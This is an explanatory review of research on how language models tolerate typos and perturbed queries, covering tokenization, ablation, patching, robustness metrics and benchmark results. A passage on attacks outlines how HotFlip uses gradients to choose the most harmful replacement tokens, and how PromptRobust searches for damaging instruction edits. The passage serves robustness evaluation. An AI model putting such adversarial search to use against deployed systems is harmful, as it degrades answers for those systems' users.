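# Why language models often answer correctly despite typos and perturbed queries

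## What does a language model see when a query contains a typo?

A large language model is a neural network that answers a question by predicting what text comes next. Asked for the word that means "a young swan", a capable model produces "cygnet". Asked about "a youneg swan", it will most likely produce "cygnet" again. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, tested ten models on dictionary definitions like this one. For each model, they took only definitions it had already matched to the right word, then inserted one stray letter or digit into an important word of each definition. The models' accuracy on the altered definitions ranged from 69 percent for Llama 3.2 1B to 96 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B.

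The altered question is called a perturbed query, and the original is called the clean query. A human reader can understand "youneg" by noticing that it is "young" with an extra letter. A language model can't spot the extra letter as directly because it doesn't receive text as individual letters.

### From letters to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually a single token, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into several shorter tokens. It then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector (a list of values) stored under each number and works with those vectors from then on.

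In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". The extra token shifts everything later in the question by one position. Neither piece is the original token, and "you" is a common word whose meaning has nothing to do with age. The vectors for "you" and "neg" don't indicate that the intended word was "young".

The pieces a misspelled word splits into depend heavily on where the typo falls. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) misspells "development", also a single token, in three ways. "Develpoment" becomes "de", "vel", "p", "oment". "Develoment" becomes "de", "vel", "oment". "Develfopment" becomes "dev", "elf", "op", "ment". A person would see three versions of one mistake, but the first two token sequences have little in common with the third.

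This splitting of a word into more and smaller pieces than usual is called fragmentation. Correctly spelled words can fragment too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the examples of "Ostriches", which one tokenizer splits into "O", "str", "ich" and "es", and "bury", which becomes "b" and "ury". In one of its examples, replacing "bury" with "hide" was enough to correct a wrong prediction. A typo may therefore do harm in two ways at once, by making the letters wrong and by removing the familiar token.

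Separating the effect of a typo from the effect of fragmentation requires a control. Tsuji and colleagues compare the misspelling "you", "neg" with the correctly spelled "young", artificially split into the same number of pieces, "y" and "oung". Any component that reacts equally to both is reacting to the fragmentation and not to the typo. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction, using typos as a comparison class for text whose visible letters stay the same while its segmentation changes.

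The effect of a typo also depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers which favour whole words tend to be more vulnerable to noise, since one changed character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while tokenizers with smaller units split words more consistently. At the extreme, a tokenizer that cut every letter separately would turn "young" into five tokens and "youneg" into the same five plus an extra "e".

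### From tokens to an answer

The model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token position it keeps a running representation, which starts as the looked-up vector and which each layer updates by adding something to it. (Papers also call it the hidden state or the residual stream.) Leaving out some details of scaling and order, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

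$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{k} a_{k,i}^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a_{k,i}$ is the contribution of attention head $k$ and $m_i$ that of the feed-forward part of the layer.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, and Tsuji and colleagues note that in models of this type the weights sum to 1. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. A head at "neg" can therefore use information from "you". Since "neg" is not yet available at "you", any reconstruction of "young" from these pieces must happen at "neg" or later.

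The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It consists of two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them, and each value that function outputs is called a neuron. In the simplest design, a neuron compares the position's current representation with a stored pattern, and the better the match, the more strongly it adds its own fixed vector to that representation. Because a layer holds thousands of neurons, researchers search them for stored facts and for narrow skills such as handling typos.

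After the last layer the model converts the final representation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The answer probability is the probability it gives to the correct answer as the continuation of the query. If the answer $a$ has several tokens, this is a product:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.8, and then gives the second 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. A typo can lower this probability a lot without changing the answer if the model always picks the most likely next token, as in the experiments of Tsuji and colleagues, and the right token remains the most likely at each step. The typo may therefore have affected the model's computation even when the answer stays the same.

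### Switching parts off and swapping them

Most of the evidence about what happens inside the model comes from two techniques. One is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component and measure what gets worse. Tsuji and colleagues did this by setting a neuron's output, or all of an attention head's attention scores, to zero.

It is easy to read too much into a drop in accuracy after ablation, because switching off even randomly chosen components can break a network. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off 10 randomly chosen heads of the 672 in Llama 3.2 3B, the model often produced strings that were not words. They concluded that the loss probably did not come from hitting especially important heads by chance. Ablation experiments therefore need a random control, and claims about typos need a further check. Suppose a model correctly answers 100 percent of clean queries and 90 percent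 of perturbed ones, and ablating some neurons lowers these figures to 80 and 72 percent. The neurons matter, but the perturbed score is still 90 percent of the clean score (a ratio known as retention), so the damage is to answering in general. A specificity test measures whether ablation lowers retention.

Activation patching goes the other way and repairs a damaged run. The experimenter runs the model on the clean query and stores its internal values, runs it on the perturbed query, and at one chosen place overwrites the perturbed value with the clean one. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, express the result as a percentage recovery. For any measure $O$ of the model's output,

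$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}} \times 100$$

Suppose the answer probability is 0.9 on the clean query and 0.3 on the perturbed one. If patching in a single head's clean output raises it to 0.45, that output recovers 25 percent of the loss. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) uses a simpler measure. It takes the questions that the model gets right when clean and wrong when perturbed, and reports the share that patching a given layer corrects.

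Patching requires token positions in the two runs to match, and a typo often breaks that match. "Young" occupies one position and "youneg" two, so it's unclear which of the two should receive the clean value. Chan and colleagues therefore patch only for the perturbations that keep the number of tokens fixed: replacing tokens with random ones and shuffling them. Their patching results don't cover keyboard typos or fragmentation. Informative experiments also avoid replacing the representation at every position of a layer, since that would just rerun the clean question from that layer onwards and guarantee full recovery.

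### What each perturbation destroys

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) defines a perturbation as a function $\mathcal{P}$ that changes a question $q$ into $q'$ but leaves the answer choices, the supporting text and the correct answer $y$ unchanged. In one of its examples, a question about logical fallacies begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes".

Researchers usually sort perturbations by the size of the edit. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) divides the literature into character-level, word-level and sentence-level work. But explaining how a model copes requires knowing which clues remain, and edits at the same level can leave different ones. Shuffling words and replacing them with synonyms are both word-level edits, yet shuffling keeps every word and destroys the order, while a synonym keeps the order and most of the meaning.

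| Perturbation | Example | What it destroys | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slip | "reason" becomes "reaspn" | one letter, and usually the word's own token | the other letters, in order |
| Scrambled letters | "problem" becomes "porblem" | the order of letters, and usually the token | the full set of letters |
| Recognition error in scanned text | "O" becomes "0", "I" becomes "1" | the identity of the character | its shape on the page |
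| Added spaces or invisible characters | a gap inside a word | the joins between letters | every letter, in order |
| Inserted filler | "um", "you know" | the closeness of neighbouring words | every original word |
| Shuffled words | "swan young a" | word order | every word |
| Replaced word | a random word instead of "young" | the word and all trace of its spelling | the rest of the sentence |
| Deleted word | "of" missing from a ratio | the word and its place | the rest of the sentence |

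The keyboard slip, the scrambled word and the fillers come from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), and the scanning errors come from *TokSuite*. Invisible characters belong with added spaces because they act the same way. A zero-width space is invisible on the screen, but it is still a character in the text, so the tokenizer has to split the text around it or give it a token.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes four types of typing mistake and the slip of the hand that causes each. A replacement happens when a finger hits a neighbouring key instead of the right one, and an insertion happens when it hits both. A deletion happens when a finger misses a key altogether, and a transposition happens when one hand gets ahead of the other and two letters change places.

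The most important distinction in the table is between errors that leave part of the word intact and errors that remove the whole word. After a slip or a scramble, the remaining letters still help identify the original. When a word is replaced or deleted, only the context does, and a replacement is also misleading. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that models recover the meaning of scrambled words mainly from word form, whereas human readers shift between form and context as needed. If that holds more widely, good performance on "porblem" is weak evidence that a model will do well when a word is missing.

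Studies also use the same name for different amounts of damage. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* alters one character in each of 5 to 30 percent of the words. Kodavali and Singh alter up to 50 percent of the words. Other experiments set a rate per character. Altering 5 percent of characters does much more damage than altering 5 percent of words, because it affects more than a fifth of all five-letter words.

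### Paraphrases, attacks and changed questions

A paraphrased question, such as "What do people call a swan in its first months?", looks like a perturbed query but poses a different problem. Every word is intact, so a model that fails on it has trouble with the wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite that applies many alterations to existing benchmarks, sorts the alterations by the part of the prompt they affect and puts paraphrases in a separate category from typos and spacing errors. In its results, typos and spacing errors lowered every model's accuracy by several points, while paraphrases lowered most models' accuracy by about one point or less.

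Another related kind of perturbation is an edit chosen by search to make the model fail. Chan and colleagues use a version of the HotFlip attack, which picks positions at random and uses the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest) to shortlist the 50 most harmful replacement tokens for each. It then tests these tokens and keeps the most harmful one if it raises the error. In all six models they tested, the chosen tokens disrupted the output more than random tokens at the same positions. This is a worst case, which is relevant to security, but we can learn little from it about the effect of accidental typos.

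Random and adversarial typos are not always clearly separated in practice. Tsuji and colleagues insert a random character, but they use gradients to place it in the words that matter most for the answer. Their figure of 69 to 96 percent therefore probably understates how well the same models would do with randomly placed typos.

Some typos change the question. If "What is the capital of Australia?" loses two letters, it can become a question about Austria. "Vienna" is then correct for the question as written, but the user wanted "Canberra". The assumption that a typo leaves the correct answer unchanged has failed, and the tokens may give no sign of this, since "Austria" is a properly spelled word. Languages with accented letters allow many such typos. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) mentions the Polish "kąt" (angle), which without its accent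 becomes "kat" (executioner).

Researchers don't agree on whether a model should answer the question as written or the one the questioner probably meant. *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers* (2025) treats the original question as the intended one. In its example, the query names New Zealand, but the accompanying knowledge concerns the last man executed in Australia, and the model gets credit for correcting the country. That is reasonable when a passage shows what the questioner meant, but much less so for a question about a capital with no accompanying passage. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) cites a dataset question asking which "French kind" issued a declaration, presumably meaning "king". It leaves open whether systems should read the question charitably, but objects to scoring such cases without discussing them.

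Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed for it is lost. They had a language model judge 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions, and it found five failures, such as a split that broke up "greater than" and a deletion that removed "of" from a relation between quantities. On a smaller sample, its judgments agreed with those of three human experts in 94 percent of cases. Judges who can see the original question may overlook what is missing from the altered one, so the true failure rate could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the several percentage points of accuracy that models lose on these same alterations.

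## How is tolerance of perturbed queries measured?

A loss of several percentage points means one thing for a model that answers 90 percent of clean queries correctly and another for a model that answers 40 percent. Let $A_c$ be a model's accuracy on clean queries and $A_p$ its accuracy on the same queries after perturbation. The two simplest measures are the accuracy drop $D$ and retention $R$:

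$$D = A_c - A_p \qquad\qquad R = \frac{A_p}{A_c}$$

*PromptRobust* (2023), an early test of language models on deliberately damaged instructions, uses a "performance drop rate" equal to $1 - R$, the drop as a fraction of the clean score, because absolute drops are hard to compare when models start from different scores. Absolute and relative drops can lead to different conclusions. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, the smallest and largest Gemma models each lose a little over two points at a typo rate of 10 percent, which is 9.9 percent of the small model's clean score but only 3.7 percent of the large one's.

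Ratios become erratic when the clean score is low. In one experiment, *PromptRobust* tested Vicuna on instructions damaged to mislead another model, T5-large. For one type of attack, the average drop rate was −1.39, which would mean that Vicuna scored 2.39 times as well on the damaged instructions as on the clean ones. The standard deviation was 5.67, so a few cases with clean scores near zero probably account for most of that average. Dividing the average damaged score by the average clean score is safer than averaging many ratios.

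### Gains and losses

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when they are clean and 76 when they are perturbed. It answers 70 correctly in both forms, 10 only when clean, 6 only when perturbed, and 14 in neither form.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 80 − 76 | 4 points |
| Retention | 76 / 80 | 95% |
| Retention among questions right when clean | 70 / 80 | 87.5% |
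| Answers that switch between right and wrong | (10 + 6) / 100 | 16% |

The net drop is only 4, but 16 answers changed between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls such changes "flips" and counts them to compare a language model with a compressed copy of itself. The count works equally well when the model stays the same and the question is perturbed. A broader version counts every changed answer, including a switch from one wrong answer to another, so it doesn't require knowing the correct one.

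The figures of 69 to 96 percent from Tsuji and colleagues are the share of questions answered correctly in clean form that were still answered correctly after perturbation. Because this measure leaves out questions that were first answered wrong, it can register losses but never gains. If a model's answers vary from run to run, even a perturbation with no effect will look slightly harmful. For example, if a model answers 80 clean questions correctly but gets 3 of them wrong when asked again, a harmless perturbation would score about 96 percent.

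That kind of variation can be large. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed the answers of closed models (those whose weights are private) about as often as repeating the identical question did. Only one of them, gpt-6-luna, clearly changed its answers more often after reordering. *Exact on Paper* (2026) examined software speed-ups that should in theory leave a model's answers alone. Some 70 percent of the flips fell on the tenth of questions where the model's two most probable tokens came closest, and the same near ties predicted flips after a plain restart equally well. (The length of the output predicted them almost as well, so near ties may not be the whole explanation.)

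A study of typos needs to run the clean questions twice. If 16 answers in 100 change when typos are added, but 5 in 100 change when the clean questions are repeated, only the difference of 11 is evidence about typos. Romanou and colleagues ran each query once, so they treat the variation between versions of a question as an upper limit on the perturbations' effect.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of questions. Suppose that on 100 questions, a perturbation changes 10 answers from correct to wrong and 6 from wrong to correct, a drop of 4 points. If both kinds of change were equally likely, 16 changes would split at least this unevenly about 45 percent of the time, so the drop is very weak evidence of harm. With the same proportions on 1,000 questions, 100 lost and 60 gained, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 500.

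Comparing flips across models requires care because accurate models can change fewer answers. When an answer changes, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, so a model that is right 95 percent of the time on both the original and perturbed queries can change at most 10 answers in 100.

### The correction for guessing

A model that understood nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose accuracy on such questions falls from 40 to 35 percent. Retention is 87.5 percent, which sounds mild. But assume that the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing right. Then

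$$A = k + (1-k)g \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

With $g = 0.25$, the share the model knows falls from 20 to 13.3 percent. Retention corrected for guessing is the ratio of the two:

$$R_g = \frac{A_p - g}{A_c - g} = \frac{35-25}{40-25} \approx 67\%$$

Without the correction, this model would still have a retention of 62.5 percent if a perturbation reduced it to pure guessing. The correction makes little difference at high accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, retention is 94 percent uncorrected and 92 percent corrected. The correction stops being useful very close to chance, where a one-point drop from 27 to 26 percent gives a corrected retention of 50 percent.

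Correcting for guessing can also reverse a comparison between tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* concludes that typos reduce performance less on XNLI, in which a model chooses one of three possible relations between two sentences, than on MGSM, a set of maths word problems with free-form numerical answers. For one Gemma model, raising the typo rate from 10 to 70 percent lowered the XNLI score from 55.8 to 43.2 and the MGSM score from 53.8 to 38.8. The model therefore kept 77 percent of its score on XNLI and 72 percent on MGSM. Subtracting the 33.3 percent expected from guessing from both XNLI scores reduces the share kept on XNLI to 44 percent, well below the 72 percent on MGSM. One model is not enough to overturn the paper's conclusion, but guessing probably accounts for some of XNLI's apparent resilience.

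The corrected figure is an estimate because the formula assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options. A model that can rule out one option has a better chance than $g$ of guessing correctly, and a model that tends to guess "C" will be right about as often as "C" is the correct answer.

### Probability and likelihood

Accuracy registers only whether the right answer came out on top. The fall in answer probability also registers damage that leaves the answer in place. For a clean query $q$, its perturbed version $q'$ and the correct answer $a$, it is

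$$\Delta P = \frac{P(a \mid q) - P(a \mid q')}{P(a \mid q)}$$

If the answer probability goes from 0.60 to 0.54, $\Delta P$ is 10 percent. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), which investigates how models store facts, uses this measure. It also measures effects on the output itself by taking the perturbed queries that a model gets wrong and counting how many the model gets right after the experimenters strengthen certain neurons. This count starts at zero and can only rise, so it means little unless it is compared with the count after strengthening random neurons.

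For a longer passage, researchers can measure the change in the likelihood of text. Take a fixed text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that follows either a clean context $c$ or a perturbed one $c'$. The average loss per token is

$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t}) - \log P(x_t \mid c', x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the part of the text before token $t$. A loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that each token has become half as probable on a typical (geometric) average. Perplexity, a common measure in this field, is the exponential of the average negative log probability, so the same loss doubles it. The text being scored has to be identical in both cases. A misspelled sentence is itself less probable than a correct one, but a model that assigns it a low probability is right about how people usually write. Fragmentation also changes the number of tokens,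 which distorts any average per token.

All these measures use only the model's output. Measures of how far its internal representations move are a separate matter.

### Choices that move the result

Two studies can apply the same formula to the same model and get very different results, partly because they place the errors differently. The typo generator in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* picks words at random, favouring long ones because people mistype those more often. It skips numbers, since changing one could change the problem. *PromptRobust* instead searches for the most harmful edits to the instruction that accompanies each question, and leaves the question itself intact. Many questions share one instruction, so a single edit can lower the score on all of them.

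A search for harmful edits also tunes them to the model it targets. In *PromptRobust*, GPT-4 lost 8 percent of its score on average and ChatGPT lost 18 percent, but the search had targeted ChatGPT. *PromptRobust* acknowledges that GPT-4 may look better simply because the edits transferred to it poorly.

Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy falls fairly steadily as typos accumulate, so a retention figure applies only to the amount of noise tested. Their headline figures are the drops for the most harmful perturbation in each group, and a group with more perturbations has more chances to include a bad one.

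Realistic typos can lower scores much less than random ones. With a typo rate of 40 percent, one Gemma model scored 26.0 on the maths problems with random errors that ignored the keyboard layout, 36.2 with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and 42.7 with simulated slips between neighbouring keys. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* suggests that models' training data contained similar human typos. The Wikipedia set also contains some substituted words with a different meaning, which may be why it lowered the score more than the simulated slips did. The difference between realistic and random typos depends on the task. On XNLI, scores with random errors and simulated slips were within half a point of each other.

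Multiple-choice questions give the model hints and a chance to guess, while a model that must produce the answer itself has only the damaged question to work from. For example, someone who can't make out "a youneg swn" will do better if the options are "cygnet", "foal", "kitten" and "calf", at least if the options contain no typos.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Exact matching accepts "cygnet" and rejects "a cygnet", so if a typo makes the model answer in longer phrases, accuracy falls even though the model still gives the right word. Accepting any response that contains the right answer fixes this, but when the answer is Canberra, it also accepts "not Canberra but Sydney". Measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer removes the need to read the response, but ties the result to one fixed wording of the answer.

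### The specificity test

To check whether a component protects answers from noise in particular, the specificity test subtracts retention after ablation from retention before it:

$$S = \frac{P_p}{P_c} - \frac{P_p^{\,\text{abl}}}{P_c^{\,\text{abl}}}$$

Here $P_c$ and $P_p$ are the answer probabilities on clean and perturbed queries, and "abl" marks their values after ablation. Accuracies can replace these probabilities.

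Suppose the answer probability is 0.60 for the clean query and 0.54 for the perturbed one, and ablating the component lowers these to 0.36 and 0.324. Both probabilities fall by 40 percent, so retention stays at 0.90 and $S$ is zero. The component contributes to the answer but does not specifically protect it from the perturbation. If ablation had instead lowered the probabilities to 0.57 and 0.342, retention would have dropped to 0.60, which would be evidence of specific protection.

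Ablating neurons on clean queries alone can't show whether they specifically help a model tolerate perturbations. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) set to zero the neurons it had linked to particular facts, and the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03 percent on average, compared with 1.47 percent for neurons picked by a baseline method. These neurons matter for recalling the facts, but they could matter just as much, proportionally, with typos as without. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* uses the same symbol for the fall in probability caused by an ablation and the fall caused by a perturbation, which can confuse readers. Only the fall caused by the perturbation, measured both with and without the ablation, is evidence about whether the neurons specifically help the model tolerate perturbations.

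The test is harder to interpret with accuracy than with probability. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.90 on the clean query and 0.55 on the perturbed one, an ablation that multiplies both by 0.7 lowers them to 0.63 and 0.385 and leaves their ratio unchanged. A wrong answer can now be more probable than the right one on the perturbed query, but not on the clean query, where the right answer still has more than half the probability. If the model then fails only the perturbed query, retention in accuracy falls even though the ablation weakened both by the same proportion. A good control is to ablate random components until clean accuracy has fallen by the same amount, and then check whether retention falls as far.

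Severe ablations cause the opposite error. A model reduced to guessing on four-option questions may score 26 percent on clean queries and 25 percent on perturbed ones, so it appears to retain 96 percent of its accuracy.

### Resistance to random sampling

Some research on robustness doesn't alter the question at all. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, propose a Factual Robustness Score that measures how well a fact survives a higher sampling temperature. Temperature $t$ controls how randomly the model picks its next token, by changing each token's probability $P(x)$ to

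$$P_t(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_j P(x_j)^{1/t}}$$

At a temperature near 0, the model always picks the most probable token. At 1, it samples from the probabilities it computed, and above 1, unlikely tokens become more likely to be picked.

For each of five models, Fastowski and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They then raised the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 2.0, sampling ten answers at each step. The breaking temperature $t_b$ is the first at which fewer than half the answers are right. They combined it with the entropy $H$ of the original answer, which is 0 if the model put all its probability on one token at each step and 1 if it was evenly split among ten:

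$$f = (1-H)^d\,(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1} \qquad\qquad \text{FRS} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

The exponent $d \geq 1$ sets how heavily the score penalises uncertainty. With $d = 1$, a fact with an entropy of 0.1 that breaks at a temperature of 1.4 has $f \approx 2.12$ and a score of about 0.76.

That is also the average for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen 2.5 14B had the highest average, about 0.93. Larger models generally scored higher within a family, but Qwen 2.5 3B (0.86) beat the larger Llama 3.1 8B (0.81). Numerical answers tended to be the most stable and people's names the least. The paper combines entropy and breaking temperature because they were only weakly related.

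The high averages depend on the convention of scoring a fact that never breaks in the tested range as 1. A fact that breaks at 2.0, the highest temperature tested, can score at most 0.8. An average of 0.93 therefore means that at least about two-thirds of that model's facts never broke, and the score can't distinguish among those facts.

A high score doesn't imply tolerance of typos, because raising the temperature changes only how the model picks tokens from its probabilities, whereas a typo can change the probabilities themselves. If a user asks for the capital of Australia but a typo leads the model to read "Austria", it may answer "Vienna" at every temperature up to 2.0. Correct answers that are much more probable than the alternatives may well survive both higher temperatures and typos better, since near ties flip easily, but Fastowski and colleagues did not test their scores against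 altered questions.

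## How much accuracy survives, and which models keep the most?

Small spelling errors seriously reduced the accuracy of the neural networks that preceded today's large language models, as Belinkov and Bisk (2018) found in translation systems and Pruthi and colleagues (2019) found in text classifiers. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how models read words with scrambled letters, reviews the research that followed. Heigold and colleagues (2018) found that training on noisy text could reduce the damage, but several later studies found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, still had trouble with corrupted input. Among large language models, GPT-4 seemed the most tolerant of errors and came close to human ability.

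In recent comparisons, models typically kept between 77 and 99 percent of their typo-free score when typos affected a tenth of the words. Only part of that variation reflects real differences between models.

### Results for frontier and open models

Romanou and colleagues ran eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks that cover general knowledge, science, maths, logic and common misconceptions. Their typo generator has a 50 percent chance of altering each word, and the same chance of altering each character in an affected word, which produces more typos than most people make. It leaves equations unchanged.

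| Model | Clean score | Score with typos | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 4.3 | 95% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 7.5 | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 57.6 | 7.1 | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 7.5 | 89% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 9.3 | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 79% |

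GPT-5's position is hard to interpret because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. In that mode, it scored lower than Qwen3 4B, a model from a much smaller class, even on clean questions.

Deleting stop words (short, common words such as "of" and "the") did comparable harm, lowering the eight models' scores by 4.6 to 8.3 points. Claude lost the most, 6.5 points, to runs of extra spaces.

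*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* includes two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 9B. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks, with one character altered in 10 percent of the words. Retention is in brackets.

| Model | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard mode | 90.8 | 81.5 (90%) | 85.8 (94%) |
| GPT-5.4, thinking mode | 90.5 | 75.8 (84%) | 81.8 (90%) |
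| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 (91%) | 81.8 (93%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 (84%) | 70.2 (81%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 68.0 (85%) | 63.2 (79%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 (79%) | 53.9 (77%) |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 47.6 (81%) | 45.9 (78%) |

GPT-5.4 in standard mode was no more tolerant overall than GPT-4o, which is about two years older. In thinking mode, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard slips, which the paper highlights as the largest loss of any configuration. Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.6 points, but from a much lower starting score, so it lost a larger share of its correct answers. Fillers such as "um" lowered the four open models' scores by at most 2 points on any benchmark.

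None of these comparisons includes the flagship models released later in 2026. GPT-5.4 did not clearly improve on GPT-4o, so the newest models may still have the problem.

The paper's figures also vary a lot. In its main results, keyboard slips lower Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by 18 points. In two other experiments with the same model, benchmark and error rate, the drop was 5 points in one and 38 in the other, which used only 100 questions.

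### Does the amount of noise explain the differences?

In most studies, scores fall as noise increases, but the noise rate explains surprisingly little of the difference between studies. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept 79 percent of its average score with keyboard slips in 10 percent of the words. In Kodavali and Singh's experiments, it kept 97 percent of its score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with typos at the same rate, and 90 percent when half the words had typos.

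The gap grows at higher error rates. With errors in 30 percent of the words, the average score of the four open models in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* fell from 74 percent to below 40. Guessing on the paper's three multiple-choice benchmarks and failing every maths problem would give an average of 31 percent. At the same error rate, the twelve models that Kodavali and Singh tested lost only 2 to 7 points on MMLU.

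One likely reason is that Kodavali and Singh left the answer options clean, so the models could still take hints from them.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on a small sample of legal exam questions, with one typo in every four, three or two words. Accuracy generally fell, but for some models it did not fall steadily as the typos became denser. The unevenness may be chance, given the small sample. One model, gpt-4.1-nano, began several answers with "Likely a typo", although the prompt asked for only a multiple-choice answer.

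### Do larger models keep more?

In several studies, larger models kept more of their accuracy when the input contained typos or other errors. Tsuji and colleagues found this after putting up to 16 typos into each of their dictionary definitions. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also found that typos hurt larger models less, but still affected them. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) used real errors and found the same pattern in the mT5 family, where the version with 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) lost the least accuracy and the version with 300 million lost the most.

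Kodavali and Singh, however, found no clear correlation between size and tolerance. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tests 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families using MulTypo, a typo generator that simulates slips on each language's keyboard layout. Its introduction states that size does not guarantee robustness, but its results section reports mild gains from size.

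Much of this dispute comes from the choice of measure. Each of the six rows in the table below compares a small model with a larger one from the same family. The first two rows use scores from Romanou and colleagues, the third uses Kodavali and Singh's MMLU scores with typos in half the words, and the last three use MulTypo's averages with typos in 10 percent of the words.

| Smaller and larger model | Points lost | Retention | Retention corrected for guessing |
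|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 9.3, 7.1 | 79%, 89% | 50%, 82% |
| Qwen3 4B, 32B | 9.3, 7.5 | 88%, 91% | 82%, 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5, 7.1 | 88%, 90% | 74%, 83% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 12B | 2.4, 2.3 | 90%, 96% | not available |
| OLMo 2 1B, 13B | 1.7, 1.7 | 91%, 96% | not available |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 1.7, 2.9 | 94%, 94% | not available |

The larger model clearly loses fewer points in only two of the six cases, but it keeps a larger share of its clean score in five and ties in the other. Correcting for guessing (at 25 percent, which is approximate for the first two rows) makes the larger model's advantage look even greater in the third row. Llama 3.2 1B lost fewer points than Llama 3.1 8B because its clean score was 46 percent, only 21 points above guessing, so it had fewer points to lose.

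The same problem affects the smallest models in the MulTypo tests. A model that guessed on the three multiple-choice tasks and scored zero on maths and translation would average roughly 16 or 17. OLMo 2 1B averaged about 18 on clean text, so typos could hardly lower its score.

The corrected figure of 50 percent for Llama 3.1 8B is the least reliable in the table. When Romanou and colleagues put quotation marks around its prompts, the model scored 21.9, which is worse than guessing. It probably often failed to answer in the required format, and the correction doesn't account for that.

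Points lost show how many extra mistakes typos will cause. Retention is more relevant to whether larger models are better at understanding misspelled text. Within a family, larger models retain more of their accuracy, but the advantage is modest. For Qwen3, eight times as many parameters reduced the share of correct answers lost from 12 to 9 percent.

Across model families, size is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model keeps. With typos in half the words of MMLU questions, Gemma 7B lost 3.4 points from a clean score of 61.8, while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, lost 6.8 from 76.9. Gemma kept a larger share of its score even after correcting for guessing. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found an average loss of 2.27 percent for the mT5 models, 3.67 percent for Falcon and 4.27 percent for BLOOM, even though the Falcon and BLOOM models were larger.

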